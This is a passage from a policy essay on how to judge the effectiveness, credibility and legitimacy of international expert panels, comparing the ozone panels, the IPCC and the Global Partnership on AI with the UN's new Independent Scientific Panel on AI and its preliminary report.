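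In the last row, the regime has done harm. This is a real possibility, but the standard version of the score leaves it out because it runs from 0 to 1. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) warned that a central AI institution that survives without being effective could become an obstacle to better efforts. A weak panel could do this by taking up the best experts' time or by giving governments an excuse to wait for its next report.

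In one application, researchers asked specialists on each country to estimate what its emissions would have been without the regime. They calculated the best result as the level of emissions that would minimise total costs for all the countries. Other options are to simulate the decisions governments would have made without the regime, or to start with the situation before it and estimate how much of the later change it plausibly caused.

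Hovi and colleagues answer several objections from the political scientist Oran Young. The original method modelled the world without a regime as a Nash equilibrium, in which no country can do better by changing only its own policy. Young pointed out that there may be several such equilibria, and he thought the method would make regimes look better than they are by assuming no cooperation without them. He also argued that people disagree about what the "best possible" result is, and that the score leaves out what governments learn from a regime unless that learning changes their behaviour. Hovi and colleagues accept that there may be several equilibria and that the best possible result is open to dispute. But they reply that the alternatives have the same problems, and that a biased baseline matters less in comparisons. If the estimates before and after a reform are wrong by roughly the same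 amount, comparing them can still show whether the reform helped.

Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, held that the fundamental problems with the no-regime world and the optimum remained. Grundig (2012), in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, added that the score does not deal adequately with time. This seems particularly serious for AI, because the defence of comparisons assumes that the bias stays roughly constant, but what governments would do about AI without a UN panel can change a lot in a year as models improve and countries pass laws.

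Giving the UN Panel a score of 0.14, or any other number, would therefore be foolish. The formula is still useful because an evaluator who uses it must state what the Panel is being compared with. For the Panel, the no-regime level is certainly above zero, since the Safety Report, the OECD's work and the research that the Panel summarizes would all exist without the Panel. Clark and colleagues found tentative evidence that an assessment's influence depends on the competition it faces from other information, and the UN Panel faces a lot of competition.

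The baseline also varies by country. British officials would know a good deal without the Panel, because Britain's AI Security Institute tests models itself. The Panel should make more difference in countries that have no such institute, so an evaluator who looked only at London, Brussels and Washington could miss most of its effect.

The estimate of the best possible result should also be realistic. An advisory panel can't reach 10 on a scale of cooperation, because it can't make anyone cooperate. If the most such a panel could bring about is 6, then with a baseline of 3 and an actual level of 4 it scores 0.33, rather than the 0.14 it would score if the best possible result were set at 10.

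### The ozone panels

The ozone assessments are the most commonly cited example of expert advice changing what governments did. Their history is documented well enough to show how much the assessments contributed to that change.

In the mid-1970s, scientists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, would break up high in the atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. About ten years of argument followed. An international scientific assessment appeared in 1981, and a larger one, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, ran to three volumes.

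According to UNEP, scientists in 1985 could not yet distinguish any ozone loss caused by CFCs from natural variation. They predicted that if emissions kept growing, substantial losses were likely within decades and the ozone layer would then take decades or centuries to recover. That March, governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna that committed them to address the problem but left specific controls for later.

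Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, did not remember it as the cause of the agreement. In testimony to the US Senate, Benedick (2005) said that the hole did not fit the theoretical models at the time and might not have been caused by humans, so the negotiators had to work largely from predictions.

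Some of the advice the negotiators received was specific. According to calculations in a paper that UNEP circulated during the negotiations, a true global freeze on emissions of three CFCs and two halons (bromine compounds for fighting fires) would keep ozone loss below 2% by 2050. The scientists warned that controls on CFC-11 and CFC-12 alone would still let chlorine in the atmosphere grow significantly, because use of a third chemical, CFC-113, was rising. The Protocol of September 1987 covered the main long-lived CFCs and the halons, and required a freeze on CFCs followed by a 50% cut. The negotiators may have had other reasons for making the treaty broad, but they avoided the narrow controls that the scientists had warned against.

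In a 2003 book on the ozone regime, Parson argued that authoritative assessments were crucial at this stage because they limited what people could credibly say in the policy debate and shaped the agreements that followed. He thought they gave scientific claims a power to change behaviour that even well-verified claims lacked on their own. The idea that CFCs destroy ozone was about a decade old by then, which fits his view that being right was not enough. His argument also complicates the contrast between process and product, because an assessment is a document that delegates can cite, but its authority comes from who wrote it and how.

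The science became much firmer after governments had signed the Protocol. Researchers established that chlorine and bromine from human activity caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and they detected falling ozone in the northern hemisphere in winter. The Protocol required the parties to review its controls in 1990, and the panels reported before that first review. Their chairs presented the findings to a working group of the parties and answered questions. According to UNEP's *Final Report* of that meeting, Robert Watson, one of the scientists, also described how different control options would affect chlorine levels and the ozone layer. The parties then tightened the treaty several times.

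| Period and decision | What the panels reported | What the parties agreed | Projected chlorine and bromine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1990, London | Human activity causes the Antarctic hole; ozone is falling in northern winters | Complete phase-outs, more chemicals covered, an interim fund for developing countries | Much slower growth between 2000 and 2040 |
| 1990–1992, Copenhagen | Losses outside the tropics in both hemispheres; substitutes could nearly eliminate CFCs by 1995–1997 | Earlier phase-outs; controls on methyl bromide and on HCFCs, the transitional substitutes for CFCs | A peak, for the first time |
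| 1992–1997, Vienna and Montreal | Alternatives exist for most uses of methyl bromide | Caps or phase-outs for every listed chemical in every member country | No return to growth, if all comply |

The measure in the last column is well chosen. Skin cancers take decades to appear and have other causes, but instruments can measure chlorine in the air, and its level changes long before cancer rates do. By 1998 the scientific panel could report that ozone-depleting compounds in the lower atmosphere had peaked in about 1994. An equivalent for AI would be something measurable that changes well before the harm does, such as how long it takes testers to get past the safeguards of leading models.

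The table cannot prove that the findings caused the decisions, because a finding may come before a decision without prompting it. The table also comes from a report that the panels' own leaders helped to write. The options in the reports are better evidence. For example, UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports* (1991) set out a faster phase-out as its first option, and the parties agreed on faster phase-outs in Copenhagen the next year.

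Parson credits this tightening mostly to the technology panel, which judged how quickly industry could do without the chemicals. Earlier attempts to answer that question had failed. In 1979 the Rand Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and the National Academy of Sciences put the limit at 50%. Advocates of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to show that industry was wrong. By 2002, under the Protocol, the world had cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals by 95%.

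The technology panel did better because it recruited people with the relevant expertise. It organised working groups by use, such as refrigeration, solvents and foams, and filled them mostly with engineers from companies that used the chemicals. It excluded CFC producers until 1990 because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction. Members had competing interests and knew enough to catch each other's exaggerations, so the panel could tell governments how much of a chemical they could eliminate in each use, and by when. According to Parson, its judgements were usually accurate or slightly cautious, governments seldom disputed them, and critics called the panel too timid about as often as too bold.

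Governments also kept giving it new questions, which Parson takes as a sign of their approval. At Copenhagen, for example, they gave it a role in identifying the "essential uses" of the controlled chemicals. Repeated requests like these are fairly good evidence that a body is useful, and they would be easy to record for an AI panel.

Some of the panel's effect came through companies rather than governments. Engineers in the working groups solved problems together, took the solutions home and urged others in their industries to adopt them, which kept companies ahead of the legal requirements. An evaluator who counted only treaty amendments would have missed this benefit of the panel's process.

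Parson argues that companies lent the panel their best people mainly because the Protocol already required a 50% cut and tougher limits looked likely, so firms that depended on CFCs urgently needed help. When companies believed they could block further controls, they did not take part seriously and the reports were weak. If he is right, the treaty contributed at least as much to the technology panel's effectiveness as the panel did to the treaty's.

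Commentators disagree about how far the ozone case applies elsewhere. The subtitle of DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000) calls that experience "remarkably particular". Benedick (1999), in *Contrasting Approaches*, complained of "revisionists" who dismissed the treaty as an easy victory with no relevance to climate change. The years of deadlock and the failed studies of 1979 suggest that the treaty was not an easy victory at the time. But it concerned a limited set of chemicals that governments could phase out almost completely, and nobody is proposing that for AI.

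AI also lacks the pressure that made the technology panel work. The UN Panel has no treaty behind it, so resolution 79/325 gives developers no comparable reason to share what their engineers know. The rest of the technology panel's approach is easier to copy. Governments could ask the UN Panel narrow technical questions, such as how long the safeguards on an openly released model survive attempts to remove them, and the resolution gives the Panel enough freedom over its working methods to accept such questions. Experts from rival companies might be willing to check each other's answers, particularly if they expected regulation on the subject at home.

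### The climate panel and its treaties

The IPCC's reports are much more famous, but its influence on treaties is harder to establish. In *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) draw lessons for a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance. They write that one can measure the IPCC's success by the creation of the UN's climate convention in 1992, but that the IPCC "may not have been the main driver". Its first report, in 1990, gave the negotiators a common account of the science.

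The counterfactual here is clearly not zero, because governments were considering a treaty before the IPCC had reported anything. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the IPCC in 1988, it asked for "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate". In her chapter of the 2006 book, Wendy Torrance found that an assessment from a 1985 meeting in Villach, Austria, had transformed the climate debate where earlier ones had failed, partly because the political context had changed. Without the IPCC, there might well have been a convention, though perhaps a later or vaguer one. Giving the IPCC all the credit for the 1992 convention would match the first row of the table of scores, but the truth is probably closer to the third or fourth.

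In the case of the 1.5°C goal, much of the influence ran from governments to the IPCC. Hughes and colleagues describe the goal as the best-known example of something that came out of the negotiations and that the IPCC then had to assess, which gave it scientific legitimacy. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, and they invited the IPCC to report on what that would involve. The IPCC did useful work on the consequences of a goal that politicians had already chosen, but an evaluator who found "1.5°C" in both the treaty and the IPCC's reports might wrongly conclude that the scientists had persuaded the governments to adopt it. By contrast, the IPCC's reports did identify carbon dioxide and methane as gases for which governments needed to set targets.

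The Paris Agreement also gave IPCC reports a new formal role. Every five years, governments take stock of their collective progress using the "best available science", which includes the IPCC's assessments, and the result is supposed to inform their next national pledges. This makes the reports' influence somewhat easier to check, because researchers can look at whether governments revise their pledges afterwards and what reasons they give. However, a government might have made the same pledge anyway for domestic reasons and cited the IPCC later.

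The UN Panel is in a weaker position than the IPCC was in 1990, when negotiations for a convention were about to begin. The nearest equivalent to those negotiations is the "common understandings" that governments are due to discuss at the second Global Dialogue. If a finding from the Panel appears in that text, an evaluator should check whether it was in governments' drafts before the Panel published it.

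### The Global Partnership on AI

The UN Panel follows an earlier attempt to create an IPCC for AI. Cihon and colleagues recount that Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and that negotiations moved to the OECD after the G7 rejected the proposal in 2019. The result was the Global Partnership on AI, which started work in 2020 and merged with the OECD's own AI programme in 2024.

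The merger doesn't show whether the Partnership succeeded. Its members may have valued the work enough to give it a more permanent home, or they may have decided that two groups were doing the same job. Decisions by Britain and the UN are better evidence. Britain commissioned the Safety Report in 2023, and a year later the UN's Advisory Body recommended a new scientific panel, so evidently neither thought the Partnership already filled the role first planned for it. Part of the reason was surely its membership, which, like the OECD's, left out most of the world. The Partnership failed to become the IPCC of AI, though it may still have been useful to its own members.

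Cihon and colleagues worried that the public failure of a prominent AI institution could discredit later and better proposals. This did not happen with the Partnership, since the General Assembly created the UN Panel by consensus the year after the merger. A researcher who wanted to know whether the Partnership influenced policy would have to trace particular reports from its expert groups to ministries and ask officials there what they would have relied on instead.

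## What makes an expert body credible

Credibility depends on what users believe, but users can misjudge a report. A minister may trust a weak one because a Nobel laureate presented it, or reject a sound one because of who paid for it. Whether a body deserves that trust is a separate question, and outsiders can check a good deal of the answer:

- Do the people who wrote each part know its subject?
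- Could a company or a government reward or punish them for what they write?
- Which sources may they use, and how must they check the weaker ones?
- Did experts who had no part in the writing review the drafts, and did anyone make sure that the authors dealt with their comments?
- Can readers see where members disagreed?
- When somebody finds an error, how does the body confirm and correct it?

The IPCC's worst embarrassment involved failures on at least three of these points, although nobody had bribed or bullied its authors.

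### The Himalayan glaciers and the year 2035

In 2007 the IPCC working group that assesses the effects of climate change published a volume of more than 900 pages. According to one paragraph in its chapter on Asia, the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Many of the glaciers are far too thick to melt that quickly. In a letter to *Science* in 2010, Graham Cogley and three other glaciologists calculated that for the glaciers to disappear by that date, ice loss after 1999 would have had to be 25 times as fast as in the previous four decades.

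The chapter cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist* based on comments by an Indian glaciologist, Syed Hasnain. Cogley and colleagues found that the unpublished study behind the article gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. The chapter's next sentence, on how far the glaciers would shrink, seems to come from a 1996 report about all glaciers outside the polar regions. That report gave the year as 2350, but the chapter gave it as 2035.

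A careful reader could have spotted the problem without expertise in glaciers. The glaciers could not both disappear by 2035 and shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by that year. The chapter also put their present area at about three million hectares, which is only 30,000 square kilometres.

IPCC drafts go through two rounds of review, and review editors are supposed to make sure that the authors deal with the comments. The Japanese government asked how certain the claim about the glaciers was. Another reviewer pointed to research showing that some large glaciers in the region were growing, and the authors answered that they could not get hold of it. The date stayed in the report but did not appear in the summary for policymakers, which governments approve. That may be one reason so few people looked at it closely.

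The error stood for more than two years. In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper by a retired government geologist, V. K. Raina, who disputed that the glaciers were retreating so fast. The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed such claims as "voodoo science". In January 2010, after glaciologists and journalists had traced the sources, the IPCC expressed regret and admitted that it had not properly applied its own standards of evidence.

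That March, Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. Its committee, chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro, published *Climate Change Assessments* in August 2010. The committee judged the assessment process successful overall, but concluded that the IPCC could have made fewer errors by enforcing its existing review procedures. Authors had not always followed the rules for evaluating unpublished sources, and review editors had not always made sure authors responded properly to comments. The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors, and it had been slow to respond when people found mistakes.

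In 2010 and 2011 governments adopted a protocol for investigating and correcting errors in IPCC reports, a conflict-of-interest policy, and firmer guidance on unpublished sources and the duties of review editors. They also created an executive committee to deal with urgent matters between plenary meetings, and limited the terms of the IPCC's leaders. It is hard to know how many errors these reforms have prevented, though no comparable scandal has followed.

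Even before the reforms, the IPCC did well to keep the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies and let outsiders read them. That is how we know that reviewers had questioned the paragraph and what the authors did about it.

### The opposite error

The glacier paragraph exaggerated a danger, but some researchers who study assessments think that expert bodies more often understate dangers. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that scientists value restraint and fear being called alarmist, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a mild one. The paper cited comparisons in which sea level had risen faster than the IPCC's central projections and Arctic sea ice had shrunk faster than the models had suggested.

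Michael Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues took the argument further in *Discerning Experts* (2019), a book about how scientists assessed acid rain, ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet. The ice sheet could raise global sea level by more than three metres if it melted. Much of it rests on rock below sea level, so a warming ocean can melt it from underneath.

In 2001 the IPCC reported wide agreement that the West Antarctic ice sheet was very unlikely to raise sea level substantially before 2100. The models of the time treated the ice sheet as slow to respond. In early 2002, Larsen B, a large ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it began to flow much faster. The models had not predicted this, and scientists had no accepted way to calculate what it meant for the ice sheet.

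In its 2007 report, the IPCC left future rapid changes in ice flow out of its main projection of sea-level rise, which was 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. It disclosed the omission and said it could not give an upper bound, but many readers remembered only the range. The next report, in 2013, included an estimate for rapid ice flow and gave a likely range of 26 to 82 centimetres for a slightly different period.

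Oppenheimer and colleagues blame part of this on the pressure to present a single view. Suppose most members of a panel expect the sea to rise by 20 to 60 centimetres, and a few think two metres is possible. Everyone can agree that the lower range is plausible, so it becomes the consensus. The panel then leaves out the two-metre estimate, which may be what an engineer designing a sea wall to last a century most needs to know.

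IPCC temperature projections have not been noticeably too low, which is evidence against the idea that scientists have a general habit of playing down danger. When Stefan Rahmstorf, Grant Foster and Anny Cazenave compared projections with observations in 2012, sea level was rising about 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate, but temperatures were close to its projections. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) tested 17 projections from older climate models and found that 14 were consistent with the warming that followed, after allowing for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate.

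Caution about a dramatic new result can also be right. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard estimated that Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100, largely because tall ice cliffs might collapse under their own weight. Three years later Tamsin Edwards and colleagues reanalysed the work and found that this mechanism was not needed to explain past sea-level changes, and that the projections were much lower without it. A panel that had made the 2016 figure its central estimate would have looked rash.

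The evidence that expert panels err on the side of "least drama" is good for ice sheets but weak in general. A panel can correct for its timidity without raising its central estimate by reporting the outlying view next to the consensus, saying roughly how many members hold it, and explaining what would have to be true for that view to be right.

Rules that guard against one kind of error can make the other more likely. A ban on sources without peer review would have kept the 2035 date out, but in AI it would also exclude many of the most recent safety tests. Publicly punishing a false alarm discourages experts from raising alarms. It is also unclear which way an AI panel is likely to err. The need for consensus pushes it towards mild conclusions, but much of its evidence comes from companies that profit when people think their systems are powerful, which could push it towards exaggeration.

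### How the UN Panel wrote its first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had three months to prepare its *Preliminary Report*, during which it met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Bengio described the process to governments in June at the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members divided into seven working groups, on subjects ranging from the science of AI to child safety, and any member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent editorial decisions. At the end, each member had time to read the whole text and approve or reject it.

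This is a sensible way for 40 strangers to write a report in three months, but it left out some of the IPCC's safeguards. The Panel mentions no review by outside experts before publication. It describes the report as a basis for "wider consultation with external experts" later, and Bengio told governments that the Panel might set up a mechanism for this. The AI Policy Lab (2025) had proposed to the UN that a scientific advisory board oversee and peer-review the Panel's work, but resolution 79/325 did not provide for one.

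Outside reviewers would probably have caught some mistakes in the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its section on education reports gains from "AI tools that were human-centred and pedagogically driven" where teachers were well prepared. The only source cited is a 2017 article by Julian Cristia and colleagues on One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave computers to schoolchildren in Peru. That study was not about AI, and it found no effect on the children's test scores in maths or language. Two entries in the reference list have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one must be wrong.

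Neither mistake affects the report's main conclusions, and a preliminary report written at this speed was bound to contain some. But the education claim, like the glacier claim, isn't supported by its source. It also suggests that a highly competent panel can still lack the right person for a particular paragraph. Ressa told governments that the members included economists, doctors and lawyers. Most of the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* describe computer scientists. One mentions economics, and none describes a specialist in education, though the report covers both subjects. The biographies are only a few lines long and may leave out relevant experience, but outside reviewers could easily fill any gaps.

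The Panel has promised to update its findings during the year, which is different from having a procedure for correcting errors. A reader who notices the laptop study should be able to find out where to report it, who will check it, and whether the Panel will mark the correction in the published text.

### The case against its independence

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed criticism of how the Panel works, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They said that they had found no evidence of capture by industry or governments and did not doubt the members' integrity. But they objected that the Panel was asking the public to trust its members as scientists without giving people a way to check whether that trust was justified.

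The article discloses that one of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that had proposed the Panel. She therefore knows unusually well what the Panel was for, and may have a stake in seeing it follow the original plan. Her role doesn't affect most of the criticisms, which anyone can check against the report.

The UN had already answered some of them in the report, in the June briefing and in the FAQ of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which was online before the critique appeared.

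| Objection | The UN's answer | Does it meet the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments might filter the findings | The Panel had "full discretion" over content, and its findings need no UN review or approval | Yes, as far as the text is concerned |
| The secretariat belongs to a UN office with policy aims of its own | Drafting staff answer to the Panel on substance and to the UN University on administration | Partly |
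| Members' interests are not public | Members must disclose conflicts and keep their disclosures up to date | No, because the public can't see the disclosures |
| The report names donors but gives no amounts or conditions | None beyond the list of names | No |
| The report smooths over disagreement | Any member could have recorded a dissent at the end, and none did | Partly |
| Much of the evidence comes from developers | The report itself warns about such evidence | No, because it doesn't explain how the Panel allowed for the problem |
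| The Panel does not explain its priorities | Members chose the seven themes together for their relevance to policy | Only slightly |

Members' interests are the most pressing issue. In his commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke, who represented the developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote that four of the 40 members worked mainly for large American technology companies. He did not name them, but the United Nations lists members who work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Other members have founded AI companies, and one is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, which develops its own AI models.

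If each member joined only one working group, the groups had about six people each. One or two company employees could then have had considerable influence over a group's draft, even though the Panel's four can't outvote its other 36 members. A recusal rule would require these members to leave the room for some discussions, such as whether their employer's safeguards work. The UN has not said whether the Panel has such a rule.

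The European Union (2025) is stricter with the scientific panel that advises on its AI Act. Under its rules, experts "should be independent from any provider of AI systems", which would exclude the four company employees. But a complete ban would also exclude knowledge that only developers have about their models. The ozone technology panel dealt with this problem by recruiting from the users of CFCs and, at first, not from the producers. The equivalent for AI might be to recruit experts from hospitals and banks that buy AI systems, and to hear from developers as witnesses.

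Ties to governments raise the same concern. One member chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and the managing director at Sberbank also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. All the members have promised not to take instructions from any government. The promise helps, but members who depend on a government for a post may know what it would prefer to read without being told.

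Ressa told governments in June that, besides disclosure, the Panel had confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who could attend its meetings or see its documents. These measures may well protect members from pressure, but outsiders can't judge how well they work. At the same meeting, the European Union's delegate asked how the Panel managed conflicts "in practice".

Tucker and colleagues list several ways to handle disclosure of experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a public, searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to publish full declarations and have a standing committee. This seems right because so many AI experts have worked for, advised or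 taken money from the companies they study. The Panel could reasonably withhold details readers don't need, such as home addresses or the exact size of a shareholding.

Donors are a smaller problem and an easier one to solve. The report acknowledges support from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund whose wealth comes from the founder of eBay. It doesn't list the amounts, so readers can't tell whether one donor paid for most of the work or only a small part. A friendlier commentary, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), calls such funding a realistic path, since rich countries have most of the money and computing power and therefore a greater duty to help. The Panel also received no new UN money, so it probably needed donors. These are fair reasons to accept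 the funding, but they don't justify leaving out the amounts. Even Tech Policy Press, the site that published the critique, discloses that it has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

In September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the newspaper investigated the Panel's links to donors who had financed AI companies. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, from the successor to the body that reviewed the IPCC, warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report "however competent a panel may be". As of early December 2026, the UN Panel does not appear to have published a conflict-of-interest policy or its rules of procedure, and such secrecy makes reports like Ahmed's harder to answer, whatever their merits.

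### Disagreement, evidence and priorities

According to the report's disclaimer, no member "is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues misquote this as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that every member rejected something. The original only means that members were free to disagree. In the report's next sentence, the Panel describes their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

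Their underlying complaint is still partly right. The report shows disagreement in the research, as with the findings on jobs, but not among the members. Bengio said at the June briefing, which the United Nations recorded, that nobody could veto what most members thought, and that anyone who strongly disagreed could have had this stated at the end of the report. No one used this option because the members negotiated a text they could all accept.

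That is an achievement, but it is also how the least-drama effect would work. If a member thought the risk of losing control of AI was much higher or lower than the draft suggested, a compromise may have removed that view before it could become a formal dissent. Ressa's description of the report as "the floor of our concern" suggests this happened at least sometimes. The interim Safety Report, by contrast, recorded the Irish representative's objection to its tone.

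Tucker and colleagues also propose that the Panel publish meeting summaries, records of its deliberations and its responses to experts' comments. Publishing full records might make members less frank, particularly those from countries where contradicting the government is risky. The IPCC seems a better model. Once a report is finished, it publishes the drafts, reviewers' comments and authors' replies, but not transcripts of private discussions. If someone finds a serious error in the UN Panel's report, there is currently no such record to show how it got there.

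Tucker and colleagues partly overstate their criticism of the Panel's evidence. They argue that the Panel warns against relying on developers' tests but bases its own claims about capabilities largely on evidence from developers and groups close to them. One of their examples is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. That estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models but does not build them, though it often depends on developers for access to them.

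A better example is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, citing the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for the creation of the original test and had access to most of the problems and solutions, as Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025. The scores may still be right, and models from several companies have improved on many other tests. But the Panel should have told its readers about OpenAI's role, especially as it warns a page later that models can memorise the answers to tests. A short note on who paid for each important result, and who ran the test, would largely solve this problem.

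The critics complain that the report gives prominence to the most advanced AI and catastrophic risks, and treats the harms of existing systems much more thinly. The second claim is debatable, because the executive summary discusses sexual deepfakes, deaths linked to chatbots and cyberattacks before it turns to catastrophe, and the report has substantial passages on neglected languages, children and inequality. A stronger criticism is that the Panel says it focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks without explaining how it decided which ones were pressing. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) also criticises the Panel's definition of AI for leaving out the people who build the systems.

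Bengio is well known for his warnings about loss of control and Ressa for hers about disinformation, and the report stresses both subjects. Readers therefore have reason to ask whether the members weighed these subjects against others and found them more important, or whether the Co-Chairs' interests carried extra weight. The Panel could largely answer this by publishing the list of topics it considered for its next annual report, with the reasons for its choices. That report is due by May 2027, which leaves the Panel time to do this and to adopt rules on conflicts of interest and corrections like those the IPCC adopted only after a scandal.

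## Who chooses the experts and who approves the text

A government can believe that a report is sound and still refuse to be guided by it because others chose the authors and did not consult the government. Legitimacy in this sense depends mostly on who chooses the experts and who approves the final text. Governments have a large part in both decisions at the IPCC, while at the UN Panel they appointed the members but had no say over the text.

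### The vote on the 40 members

The Secretary-General recommended 40 people for the Panel from more than 2,600 applicants. The General Assembly often appoints experts without a vote. On 12 February 2026, it filled two posts on another UN body that way, but it voted on the Panel at the same meeting because the United States had asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), 117 states voted for the list, the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 UN members did not vote. Absences are common in the Assembly and do not imply opposition, but only about three-fifths of the members voted for the list.

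The American delegate objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" but criticised none of the 40 people. She called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In her view the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel can't regulate anything, so that part of her objection doesn't apply to it. The rest would apply to almost any UN panel on AI, and a better way of choosing the members would probably not have answered it. Six months earlier, the United States had let the founding resolution pass by consensus.

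Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about one expert, whom Russia had nominated. He said the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted once on the whole list, so a state could withhold support from one expert only by withholding it from the other 39 as well. The delegate's remark also suggests that governments nominated candidates, although the members serve in a personal capacity.

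The British delegate asked the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. They do not appear to have done so yet. China's delegate wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" in the Panel's work.

At the IPCC, governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments makes the selection. Under the IPCC's rules (2013), an author team should include at least one expert from a developing country, and normally two or more. IPBES works in much the same way. A panel of 25 scientists, five from each UN region, selects the authors, about four-fifths of whom are nominated by governments.

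Governments therefore influence who is available to the IPCC and IPBES, but they have less control over which individuals the scientists pick. For the UN Panel, the Secretary-General had most of the real power. He reduced the applicants to 40 names, and the Assembly changed none of them. This was quick, and it allowed people to apply whose governments would never have nominated them. But a government unhappy with the result can blame the UN's leadership more easily than it could blame scientists it had helped to elect.

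### Inside an approval session

Governments endorse different parts of an IPCC report to different degrees. They "accept" the full report, which means that they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not gone through it line by line. They "approve" only its Summary for Policymakers, usually a few dozen pages, and for that they have to agree on every sentence. The main steps are these:

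1. Experts draft an outline of the report, and governments agree on it.
2. The authors write a first draft, which other experts review. Governments and experts then review a second draft.
3. Governments send written comments on the final draft of the summary.
4. Delegates and authors meet for about five days. The scientists who lead the working group chair the session and take the summary sentence by sentence. Delegates propose changes, and the authors reply.
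5. If the delegates can't agree on a passage, they may move the argument to a smaller group, delete the passage or have the disagreement recorded.
6. Once they have approved the summary, governments accept the full report.

Much of the work in an approval session is ordinary editing. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) describes a session in Berlin where representatives of 107 countries discussed the IPCC's report on cutting emissions. Switzerland asked the authors to write that the report "assesses" the literature rather than "focuses on" it. The American delegates worried that readers might misunderstand the term "global commons", and an author replied that social scientists had defined it. Saudi Arabia and China wanted to keep a statement that the report recommended no particular goals. Switzerland, Norway and Tanzania thought the statement unnecessary,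 and one of the chairs found a sentence that everybody could accept.

Delegates may change the summary's wording, emphasis and choice of findings, but they may not make it contradict the chapters. The authors are there to prevent that, and an IPCC factsheet (2024) presents their presence as the guarantee that any changes are "scientifically robust". But authors have a much weaker case against a deletion, because leaving a finding out doesn't contradict the chapters. Chris Field, who was co-chair of another IPCC working group, said in the Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014) that scientists have a two-way valve and can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments have a one-way valve and can only move them out.

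Mach, Freeman, Field and colleagues compared successive versions of summaries and found that government review and approval generally make them longer, by at least 17%. Summaries can grow despite deletions if delegates mostly ask for explanations and delete only what they can't agree on. Deletion is then the exception, but it will tend to fall on the subjects that matter most politically.

The authors may also change the chapters after the session to make them consistent with the summary, if they list the changes in writing. This seems backwards, because a summary should follow from the report. Outsiders can at least use the list to check whether the changes were substantive.

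Approval does not commit a government to any policy, but it makes the findings awkward to dispute. A delegate whose government has agreed to a sentence about the causes of warming can hardly deny it in the next negotiation. In *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) observe that governments usually do not question the approved view in the UN climate talks.

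IPBES follows the same basic procedure, in which a plenary of member governments approves each summary line by line. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that the plenary at both bodies also sets the rules on conflicts of interest, report preparation and the role of experts. The UN Panel's members have to write such rules themselves.

### The emissions figures cut in Berlin

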